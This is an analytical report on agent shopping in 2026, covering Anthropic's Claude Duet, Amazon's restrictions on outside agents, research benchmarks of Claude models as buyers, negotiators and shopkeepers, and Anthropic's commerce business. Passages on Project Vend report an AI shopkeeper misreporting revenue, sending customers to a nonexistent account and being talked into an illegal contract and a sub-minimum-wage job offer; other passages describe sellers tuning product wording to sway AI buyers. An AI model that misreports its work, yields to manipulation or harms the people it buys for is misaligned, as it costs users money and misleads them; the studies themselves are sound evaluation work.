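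Amazon would also rather have customers use its own assistants. According to EMARKETER, Amazon claims that shoppers who use one of them, Rufus, are 60% more likely to buy something, and that Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion in annual sales. The 60% figure is weaker evidence of Rufus's effect than it looks, because people who ask a shop's assistant about a product may already be closer to buying it.

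EMARKETER argues that keeping Rufus in-house protects Amazon's search business, its advertising income and the loyalty of its paying Prime members. The risk is that customers will prefer agents that can compare several shops. People were already asking ChatGPT about 50 million shopping questions a day in 2025, according to a working paper by OpenAI's economists. Amazon's position is also a little awkward because its own Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites.

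Walmart also has an advertising business. Although it is open to shopping agents, it decides which products Muse receives, so it keeps much of the influence over shoppers that Amazon is trying to protect. Customers can't see how the products are ranked, so they can't tell whether advertising affected a product's place in the list.

Amazon may come to a similar arrangement. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with developers of outside agents. Amazon blocked Muse almost a year later, so those conversations had not led it to open its store to outside agents in general.

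### Has Amazon acted against Duet?

Amazon does not appear to have taken any public action against Duet. AFP's story on the day of Duet's launch mentioned restrictions on agents from Meta, Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, but none on Anthropic's new app. Duet may simply have been too new, and had too few users, to attract attention.

The rule Amazon applied to Muse covers any agent Amazon hasn't authorised, and neither Amazon nor Anthropic seems to have announced an authorisation for Duet, so it probably isn't allowed there. Anyone who tries it might see the same notice as Muse's users. They could also lose their account, since Amazon reserves the right to close accounts.

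Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. It had committed $8 billion for a minority stake by November 2024, and it supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. The two companies could easily negotiate access for Duet if both wanted it, and Amazon would benefit as a shareholder if Duet did well.

But Amazon had already committed that money when PYMNTS reported in 2025 that the retailer was taking precautions against Anthropic's bots, so the investment evidently doesn't exempt Anthropic from Amazon's rules. For now, a café owner who wants paper cups from Amazon should order them without Duet.

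## How well do Claude models buy, sell and bargain?

There doesn't appear to be a published test of Claude Duet's purchases. Researchers have tested other Claude models as shoppers, negotiators and shopkeepers, but those results are only indirect evidence about Duet, because none of the experiments below used Opus 5.5, the model in Duet, or included Duet's browser, memory or approval cards. In the 2026 tests, Claude models bargained well, but they sometimes bought the worse of two suitable products, and a seller could sway them with a single sentence.

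### How agents choose between products

In early experiments, an agent's choice depended partly on a product's position in the list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models pick a product for a customer with no particular requirements. All three favoured lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. But Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.1% of the time when it was listed eighth and about seven times as often when it was listed first.

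The agents in that test received the product list as data, so the effect didn't come from misreading a web page, and a connector probably wouldn't remove it. A retailer that ranks products for an agent, as Walmart does for Muse, may therefore influence what the agent buys even if the agent can see every price. The same agents also responded differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements from the shopping platform, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026).

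Agents showed a similar weakness in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, where they tended to accept the first proposal they received. Kireyev's *PriceBench* (2026) reports that this gave sellers who replied quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage over sellers who offered better quality.

Those results are more than a year old. Kireyev's own September 2026 test gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, and repeated each choice with the options in a different order. Five small models picked the first option at least 88% of the time. The other 23, including Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to differences between the hotels.

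Haiku 4.5 was among the eight models most sensitive to price. In one task it chose a three-star hotel at $148 a night, with a review score of 8.0, over a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. That seems reasonable for most travellers, though someone who wanted a treat might disagree.

Other models spent much more. On the same tasks, the average price of the chosen room ranged from $247 to $393, depending on the model. Kireyev also estimated how much extra each model would pay for one more point on the ten-point review scale, by dividing the weight the model gave to the review score by the weight it gave to price and converting the result to dollars for a $250 room. The estimate was $107 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family. Because models differ this much, Haiku's low spending is poor evidence that Opus 5.5 would also spend little.

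### How a seller's wording affects the choice

Sellers write their own product descriptions, and some sentences make agents more likely to choose a product, much as a discount would. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this effect in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

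The table gives the resulting price premiums for headphones. A premium of 8% means that the sentence made up for a price 8% higher.

| Sentence added to the description | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 1.8% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| No. 1 best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 8.0% | 8.7% | 21.4% |
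| Recommended by audio experts | 1.6% | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| Only a few left in stock | None | None | 1.6% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 7.6% | 9.3% | 22.3% |

If the 8% figure applied to paper cups, a supplier who advertised an $84 box as the number one best-seller could charge almost $7 more and still win half of Claude Sonnet's orders. The figure for cups could be quite different, because the experiment covered only headphones and coffee machines, with six pairs of products in each category. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may be harder to sway.

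Some of this influence is legitimate. If 100,000 people really have bought a product, a shopper can learn something about it from that number. The last row is more troubling because both sentences state the same fact in different words.

Claude Sonnet was less likely to choose a product marked "only a few left in stock," a common sales tactic. When the prices were equal, it chose that product just 19% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 95% of the time.

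A model can also overpay without any persuasion. Buecheler and colleagues offered the models two identical products with no added sentence, one priced 10% higher than the other. Claude Sonnet chose the more expensive one about 1% of the time, and Claude Haiku 18% of the time.

### When an approved purchase is still a poor choice

People rarely state everything they want. The café owner might ask for "more cups" and mean 12-ounce cups that fit the lids in the cupboard and arrive before Saturday. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks in which part of the request was only implied. The models averaged 51.8% accuracy when at most one requirement was implied, 36.1% with two, and 27.2% with three or more.

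Claude Opus tended to search longer than the GPT models before asking the user a question. Searching first suits an agent whose user is away, but a wrong guess at the start can waste the whole search. Duet might do better than these models on familiar orders because it can look up earlier purchases in the owner's email.

Even a clear request can lead to the wrong product. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in a simulated market in August 2026. Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, came sixth, scoring 78.4% over 200 tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 85.6%. Sonnet 5 scored higher on selling (84.7%) than on buying (73.8%), though the two roles had different tasks.

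Sonnet 5 scored below full marks on 82 of the 200 tasks. The main cause was missing or incorrect evidence in 26 of them, a mistake in carrying out the task in 21, a poor choice in 19, and a rejected or unsafe action in 11. The other five had no single main cause.

One of the poor choices shows how little a user's permission guarantees. The buyer wanted a product for at most $140 with at least 12 months of warranty, and asked for the best quality among those that qualified. Sonnet 5 found two, both with a 24-month warranty:

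| | Price | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Product Sonnet 5 bought | $91 | 82 |
| Product the buyer should have received | $108 | 96 |

The simulated market accepted the order because it was within the price limit and met the warranty requirement. Sonnet 5 was authorized to buy either product, but the buyer had asked for quality first. In a more serious case, a model bought a cheaper product with good reviews instead of the one that met a required safety check, and that purchase also went through.

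An agent can stay within its permission and still choose a worse product than others it was allowed to buy. Duet's approval card doesn't have to show the alternatives, so it might not reveal a mistake like Sonnet 5's.

### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

Most shops have fixed prices, so Duet will rarely need to haggle at a checkout. It could still negotiate by email, for instance to ask a supplier for a lower price on a year's worth of cups for the café owner.

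*Project Deal* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this kind of bargaining in December 2025. For a week, 69 of its employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, and each agent had $100 to spend. Nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

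Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market for comparison. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the buyer's saving was roughly 12%. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

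The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the two models' deals almost identically, averaging 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that chance could explain. User satisfaction, including favourable reviews of Duet, is therefore weak evidence that an agent buys well.

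Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices. Agents also didn't always buy what people needed. One employee's agent understood his taste well but bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The participants were colleagues trading small items among themselves, so the results may not carry over to a business trying to get as much money as possible from a buyer's agent.

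Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, ran a more controlled test in May 2026. Thirteen models each took part in 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. The opponent had a secret price limit, so the researchers could calculate how much of the possible gain each model won. For a buyer, the score is:

(buyer's limit − price paid) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

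Suppose the café owner would pay up to $100 for a case of cups and the supplier would accept as little as $80. At a price of $86, the owner gains $14 of the $20 between the limits and scores 0.70. Failing to reach a deal when one was possible scores zero.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.694, narrowly ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. Claude Opus 4.7 came third with 0.660, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.606. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room at each step scored 0.387. Both Claude models reached a deal in at least 98% of cases where one was possible, and never agreed to one when the two sides' limits didn't overlap.

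Every model did worse when the tone of the opponent's messages gave real clues about the opponent's attitude, even though those clues should have helped. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much, and pressure also hurt their performance. Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops, so a supplier who wrote warm emails might get a higher price from it.

### Running a shop

Claude was the seller in Anthropic's first experiment in commerce. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a self-checkout. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves.

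The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

A second phase went better. Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the company switched the shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it customer records, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

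Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claude now had to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer, so its prices rose and its promises became more realistic. An AI manager helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 target and miscalculated the remainder by about $64.

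Staff could still talk the shopkeeper into bad ideas. It nearly agreed to a type of onion contract that US law has banned since 1958, and it offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A purchasing agent that was as accommodating to suppliers as the shopkeeper was to customers could hurt the buyer too. The shopkeeper had to ask a person before paying for stock, and Duet's approval rule is similar.

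These models are old now, but *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones. It had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. The models had to find suppliers, bargain with them, set prices and deal with returns. About a quarter of the 576 suppliers were fraudulent. Each model had five attempts, and the table shows the averages for the four Claude models and for the most profitable model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

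| Model | Assets at the end | Bargaining score | Spending that went to fraudsters | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 0.67 | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 0.77 | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 0.66 | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 0.81 | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | 0.65 | 15.0% | 2 of 5 |

A bargaining score of 1 means buying at the supplier's lowest acceptable price, and accepting the first quote scores 0.50. Opus 4.7 had the best bargaining score of all 18 models and almost entirely avoided fraud, but it ended the year with less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's assets, so buying carefully and building a business are evidently different skills. Duet buys for a business that someone else runs, so the bargaining and fraud columns matter more for it than final assets.

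Newer Claude models weren't consistently better buyers. Opus 4.8 came after Opus 4.7 but got worse prices and lost more money to fraud. Opus 4.6 won the negotiation test in May but bargained less well than the other three Claude models here. Guessing Opus 5.5's ability from any of these models would be unwise.

Repeat orders were a common weakness. When the Claude models bought the same item again from the same honest supplier, they paid more than expected from a random reshuffling of their own earlier prices. Only two of the 18 models, neither of them Claude, did better. A café that reorders cups every month would want its agent to remember the lowest price it had paid and ask for that price again.

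### What a test of Claude Duet would have to measure

A useful experiment would give Duet a set of realistic orders and compare each purchase with the alternatives available at the time. It would need at least three measurements.

The first is the price Duet paid compared with the best suitable offer, including delivery. If Duet bought a box of cups for $84 when the same box was available for $71, it overpaid by (84 − 71) ÷ 71, or about 18%. Prices change often, so the testers would have to search the shops at the same time as Duet or build test shops with fixed prices. They should also change the order of the products and add sales claims to some descriptions, to see whether either affects what Duet buys.

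To judge whether an order fits the request, testers need to write a checklist in advance. For the café, it could include the cup size, the lids and the delivery date, some of which Duet would have to find in the owner's email. An order that misses an essential requirement should count as failed, however cheap the cups were. Preferences, such as quality before price, need a separate score because an order can meet every strict requirement and still ignore them.

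The testers would also count errors per order, such as a wrong quantity, a duplicate purchase or an unwanted subscription. Counting them both on the approval card and after the user's decision would help, because the first count measures Duet alone, while the second also depends on which mistakes the user caught. Orders that Duet failed to place should count too, or an agent that gave up on every difficult request would look very accurate.

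A small trial could easily miss rare errors. If Duet got 2% of its orders wrong, a test of 50 orders would have about a 36% chance of finding no mistakes, since 0.98 to the 50th power is about 0.36. The testers would need about 150 orders without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2%.

They would also need a record of what Duet saw and did. In the simulated market, Fan, Yang and colleagues found that 99 of 861 flawed attempts ended with the same result as a perfect one, so checking only the final order would have missed those mistakes. A record would also be useful outside the laboratory, because a dispute over an agent's purchase can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted (*Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026). Duet's users can't watch its browser, so outside testers would have to get these records from Anthropic or collect them from shops they built themselves.

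The results would be easier to judge if people also tried to fill the same orders in a realistic amount of time. A café owner who buys cups between customers might miss the $71 box too.

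## What does Anthropic gain from agents that shop?

Anthropic earns money from shopping agents by selling Claude subscriptions and charging businesses for how much they use Claude. It doesn't appear to take a commission on anything Claude Duet buys. It has also stayed out of advertising and payment processing, two of the main ways other companies make money from online shopping.

### Where the money comes from

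Anthropic makes an agent for buyers, supplies models and code to retailers that want their own agents, and created MCP, which many agents use to connect to shops.

| Role | How it could earn money | Documented income |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of Claude Duet | Subscriptions, or commissions on purchases | Subscriptions only |
| Supplier to retailers | Fees for using Claude models | Yes, but with no separate figure for retailers |
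| Creator of MCP | Indirectly, by making Claude more useful | None |

The best evidence on Anthropic's income is the filing it made before selling shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The money came from subscriptions and from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. Revenue in the next three months was $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reports $17 Billion Quarterly Revenue Ahead of IPO* (2026). There seems to be no published figure for how much of this came from shopping.

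Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. Sacra, a site that publishes data for investors, reports that about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together provided 74% of revenue. The other 26% came from around 40 million smaller customers, an average of roughly $230 each. That is close to the price of a year of Pro at $20 a month, but the group probably includes small firms and software developers as well as ordinary subscribers.

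Duet could increase subscription income in two ways. Some subscribers might keep a plan they would otherwise cancel, and others might move to a more expensive one because Duet's background checks use up part of their allowance. Duet also adds to Anthropic's costs, because the company pays for the computing behind those checks, while subscribers pay the same monthly fee however many checks Duet runs.

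Anthropic earns no fees from MCP, and the protocol's benefit to the company is harder to measure. 9to5Mac's *You can now use apps like Slack, Figma, and Canva* calls it the industry standard for AI-based productivity tools. Any MCP server that a shop builds for ChatGPT users can also make Claude more useful, but Anthropic's competitors benefit in the same way.

### The blueprint for retailers

On 2 September 2026, seven weeks before Duet's launch, Anthropic published what it calls a blueprint, which is working code that a company can copy and adapt to build its own agents on Claude. It contains a shopping agent for customers and a merchant agent for the people who run the shop.

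The shopping agent works inside the retailer's app or website. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* gives the example of a customer who asks for a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove for a weekend trip with two children. The agent searches the catalogue, puts together a suitable set, shows comparisons in the conversation, fills the basket and passes it to the checkout. It can remember the customer's preferences and answers questions about deliveries and returns.

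The merchant agent answers staff questions, such as what to discount to clear last season's stock. It works from the shop's sales records, warns of products that may sell out before a promotion starts, and drafts marketing campaigns. When it suggests a change nobody asked for, a person has to approve it before it takes effect.

Any company can copy the code, which comes in versions for retail, travel, telecoms and entertainment. The company can run its agents through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It still has to pay to use the model, so Anthropic can earn money each time a shopper asks a question, even if the shopper buys nothing.

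*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) explains that commerce agents already in use share a simple design, in which Claude works in a loop. Still, a small supplier would need some technical help. An executive at Wix, which makes software for building websites, said its engineers had an agent responding within 15 minutes, but connecting one to a real catalogue and refund policy takes longer. Anthropic's estimates range from days to weeks. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* warns that the company doesn't maintain the code, so retailers that copy it are responsible for what they build.

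Some large companies were using Claude this way before the blueprint came out. Shopify had a live shopping agent, and the travel site Priceline had rebuilt its assistant, Penny, on Claude. Shopify has since adapted the blueprint to connect to merchants' stores through UCP, the commerce standard it developed with Google. Claude can therefore be part of a UCP purchase even though Anthropic has not clearly committed to the standard.

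Anthropic advertises that retailers with shopping agents on Claude have seen baskets up to 35% larger and shoppers 60% more likely to complete a purchase. However, both figures come from a single retailer, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers*. In Retail Systems' *Anthropic gives retailers blueprint for AI shopping agents*, Angela Jiang, who leads product development for Anthropic's Claude platform, also attributes the larger baskets to "one partner".

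The shoppers who used the agent may already have been more likely to buy, and the same may be true of the shoppers in Amazon's identical 60% claim for Rufus. A fairer test would show the agent to a random half of a shop's visitors and compare the two halves.

### Why Anthropic "skipped the wallet"

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard* says that Anthropic built the "shopping brain" but "skipped the wallet entirely". The blueprint has no payment system, so the retailer has to connect it to a checkout, and Anthropic never handles the money. In Shopify's version, the agent fills the basket and sends the shopper to the store's existing checkout. Visa and Mastercard are among Anthropic's partners for the blueprint, so Anthropic is working with the payment industry without competing against it.

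This makes the blueprint easier to sell. A retailer may hesitate to use an agent from a company that wants to take over its checkout, and Anthropic promises that Claude is "not a storefront or checkout". The company also says it has no interest in owning catalogues or delivering goods.

Payment is also the stage that makes shoppers most nervous. In research by PYMNTS and the payments company Worldpay, 45% of consumers said they would be comfortable letting an agent complete a purchase, but 95% had at least one concern about agent commerce. Half of those in the United States would trust it more if they knew it came with fraud protection. Worldpay sells payment services, so it has an interest in that last result. Still, such concerns give an AI company a reason to leave fraud and refunds to someone else.

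Anthropic made a similar choice for buyers. Duet appears to pay through Stripe's Link, so Anthropic doesn't need a wallet of its own. If a café owner's Duet bought cups from a shop whose agent also ran on Claude, other companies would still move the money on both sides.

Anthropic is reportedly considering in-house payment systems, but it isn't clear that these would be related to shopping. With about 40 million customers, Anthropic has good reason to improve how it collects its own fees. A system that bills the café owner for Claude wouldn't pay the cup supplier, so it wouldn't replace Link.

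On 5 November 2026, Anthropic began testing a Personal Finance feature with paying subscribers in the United States. According to Anthropic, users can link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts, see their balances and spending on one page, and ask Claude about their money. The feature isn't a wallet, and Anthropic's description doesn't mention payments.

### Advertising and commissions

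Anthropic has never sold an advertisement, according to Rijo, who found no sign in the company's filing that it plans to. *Claude is connecting directly to your personal apps* reports that Anthropic promised "no paid placements or sponsored answers in conversations with Claude" when it connected Claude to consumer services such as Spotify and Uber Eats. If several connected apps could do a job, Claude is supposed to rank them by usefulness. Particle.news' *Claude Gets Everyday App Connectors for Spotify, Uber, TurboTax and More* adds that Claude asks the user to confirm any purchase or reservation made through these apps.

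The promise covers what companies can buy from Anthropic. It doesn't stop a shop from selling the top places in its own search results, which Duet may then read.

The promise doesn't rule out commissions either, since a company can collect a share of the sale price without selling any advertising. Neither the launch announcement nor the sample purchase on Duet's product page mentions a commission, and there is no public sign that Stripe or any shop pays Anthropic for Duet's orders. But Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised never to charge one.

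The revenue figures end on 30 September, three weeks before Duet launched, so they can't show what Anthropic gains from it. Agent commerce doesn't seem central to what Anthropic told investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from a close reading of the filing, and none is about shopping. Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan as using AI to improve AI. The filing is long and may still discuss commerce somewhere.

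A commission might not bring in much per user. If Anthropic took an illustrative 2%, the café owner would have to buy $1,000 of goods a month through Duet for the commission to match a $20 Pro subscription. If Duet led the owner to upgrade from Pro to a $100 Max plan, the extra $80 a month would equal the commission on $4,000 of purchases.

A commission would also reward Anthropic for higher prices. It would earn $1.68 on the $84 box of cups, compared with $1.42 on the same box at $71. That 26-cent difference could become tempting across millions of orders. Without a commission, Anthropic has no direct financial reason to prefer the more expensive box.

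Meta is more open to this kind of income. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, says Muse has no advertising but the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

### Claude Duet and its rivals

Muse is the rival with the clearest evidence of widespread use. On 21 October 2026, the day Duet launched, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that over 10 million Americans and Canadians had created a Muse agent since the app came out six weeks earlier. According to Shao's report of the call, roughly one in four of them, or at least 2.5 million people, used it each day. Meta supplied the total itself, but it is consistent with Sensor Tower's separate estimate of more than 10 million downloads by the same date.

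| | Claude Duet | Muse | Dots | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
| Intended users | Professionals and small business owners | Everyone | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Availability | US, by waitlist, since 21 October 2026 | US at launch on 8 September 2026, later Canada too | Since 29 September 2026 | In use by August 2026 |
| Price | Comes with Pro and Max during the preview | Paid tiers for heavy users | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
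| Payment method | Apparently Link | Link, or a saved card at Walmart | Unconfirmed | Single-use Link cards |
| Reported use | No figure | Over 10 million people, about a quarter active daily | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

None of these figures shows how many people buy things. Someone who sets up Muse to sort out a training plan counts towards the 10 million the same as someone who orders groceries with it every week. Stripe decided to raise Muse's credit limits, which suggests people were spending a fair amount, but Meta hasn't given a total.

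Duet and Muse pay in similar ways, so payment doesn't give Anthropic an advantage. Stripe says that at many businesses, Link issues Muse a single-use card for an approved purchase. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls Muse the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include free cover for damage. Neither Anthropic nor Stripe appears to have announced the same cover for Duet's users.

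Meta and Anthropic are aiming at different people. Meta promises that anyone can use Muse without technical experience, and its examples include booking travel, selling a car for more money and lowering a bill. Duet gives personal errands a lower priority, and Anthropic's advertising is about job candidates, contracts and investors. Someone who mainly wants help with household shopping would probably be better off with Muse, which can already use Walmart's gateway.

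### Defence, office software or shopping?

Shao suggests that Duet may be partly defensive. A personal assistant that brings together someone's email, calendar and other apps could become the first place they go to get something done. If Claude subscribers had to go to Meta or OpenAI for such an assistant, they could end up using Claude much less from day to day, even if they preferred its answers.

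The launch fits this explanation well. Duet arrived after Muse and Dots, went first to people who already paid for Claude, and cost them nothing extra. If Anthropic had wanted quick income from Duet, it would have charged for it, and if it had wanted to win over the general public, it would probably have offered a free version.

But Duet also extends what Anthropic already sells. By April 2026, more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, double the number two months earlier. In June the company introduced Claude Tag, which follows discussions in the office messaging app Slack and checks on unfinished jobs. In September it combined ordinary chat with Cowork. Duet offers similar help to an individual who has bills to follow up on and no large office to help. The main difficulty is that Team and Enterprise customers can't use Duet yet, though testing it with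 individuals before a wider release would be sensible.

These two explanations can both be right. Anthropic may have wanted a work assistant anyway and released it sooner because of its rivals.

It is harder to argue that Anthropic is entering consumer shopping, because the retailer blueprint doesn't give Claude's own users anywhere to shop. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches two commerce agents while insisting it isn’t moving into commerce* (2026) makes this point and distinguishes the agents from a service like Google Shopping. Digital Commerce 360 interpreted the blueprint as a sign that Anthropic wants to compete with OpenAI and Google in agent commerce, which is true in the sense that all three want retailers to build on their models.

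Anthropic would also start from a weak position with consumers. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

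The strongest evidence that Anthropic is pursuing consumers comes from products other than Duet. Claude can connect to Instacart, Uber Eats and Booking.com, and Personal Finance is plainly meant for private life. Anthropic evidently wants people to use Claude at home as well as at work. So far, though, it has added shopping to Claude without building a business that depends on how much people buy. A commission, a product catalogue or a Claude checkout would be better evidence of a change of plan than another connector.

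### When both sides use Claude

Suppose the café owner asks Duet for cups, and the supplier's website has a shopping agent built from Anthropic's blueprint. Both the owner and the supplier pay Anthropic. Duet should buy only what the café needs, but the supplier's agent should help the supplier sell, and Anthropic's sales page offers "bigger baskets". If both products work as advertised, the supplier's agent may try to enlarge an order that Duet is trying to limit.

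This is plausible because agents for buyers and sellers already deal with each other. Muse, for example, shops at Walmart through Sparky, the retailer's own assistant. There seems to be no record of Duet buying from a Claude-based shop agent, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has favoured either side, so for now the conflict is only one of incentives.

Basket size is a poor measure of whether the agent helped the customer. If the supplier's agent raised an $84 order to $113, an increase of about 35%, the extra $29 might pay for lids the owner had forgotten or for branded napkins nobody needed.

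Anthropic says the blueprint avoids manipulating people into buying more and ties the agent to the shop's real products and prices. Those are good defaults, but the retailer owns its copy of the code and can change it, and Anthropic doesn't maintain that copy. If a shop tried to write a pushier agent, Anthropic would have to rely on the model's training and its own rules for customers as safeguards.

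Many companies supply both sides of a deal without anyone objecting. The café owner and the supplier may both use Microsoft Excel, for example, and neither worries that it favours the other. But an agent recommends what to buy and sometimes what to pay. This makes Anthropic more like an estate agency that advises both the buyer and the seller of a house, although, unlike an estate agency, Anthropic earns nothing extra when the sale goes through.

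A large retailer could easily spend more than $100,000 a year on Claude, while the owner might pay $240. If a change to the models helped sellers at buyers' expense, Anthropic's immediate financial incentive would be to keep the sellers happy. But millions of small customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic would soon lose them if its agent became known for overpaying.

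Anthropic's legal form doesn't settle whose interests come first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people include both shoppers and retailers, and one of the shareholders, Amazon, is itself a large retailer.

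A more practical problem could arise because Duet's users can't replace Opus 5.5, while a retailer building its own agent can choose among the models Anthropic sells to developers. In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, people whose agents used a stronger model got better prices, and people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. A supplier that paid for a model that negotiates better than Opus 5.5 might gain the same advantage over the café owner when their agents negotiated a price.

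Using the same model to buy and sell could also cause trouble. A seller could test hundreds of product descriptions on Claude and keep the wording that makes Claude most likely to buy. The seller wouldn't need the blueprint, since anyone can pay to use Anthropic's models, but a retailer that already runs an agent on Claude could do this easily.

Outside researchers could test for favouritism fairly cheaply by building two test shops with the same products and prices, running one shop's agent on Claude and the other's on a competitor's model, and sending Duet the same orders many times. If Duet bought more often from the Claude shop, or spent more there, they could swap the models and see whether the preference moved with Claude.
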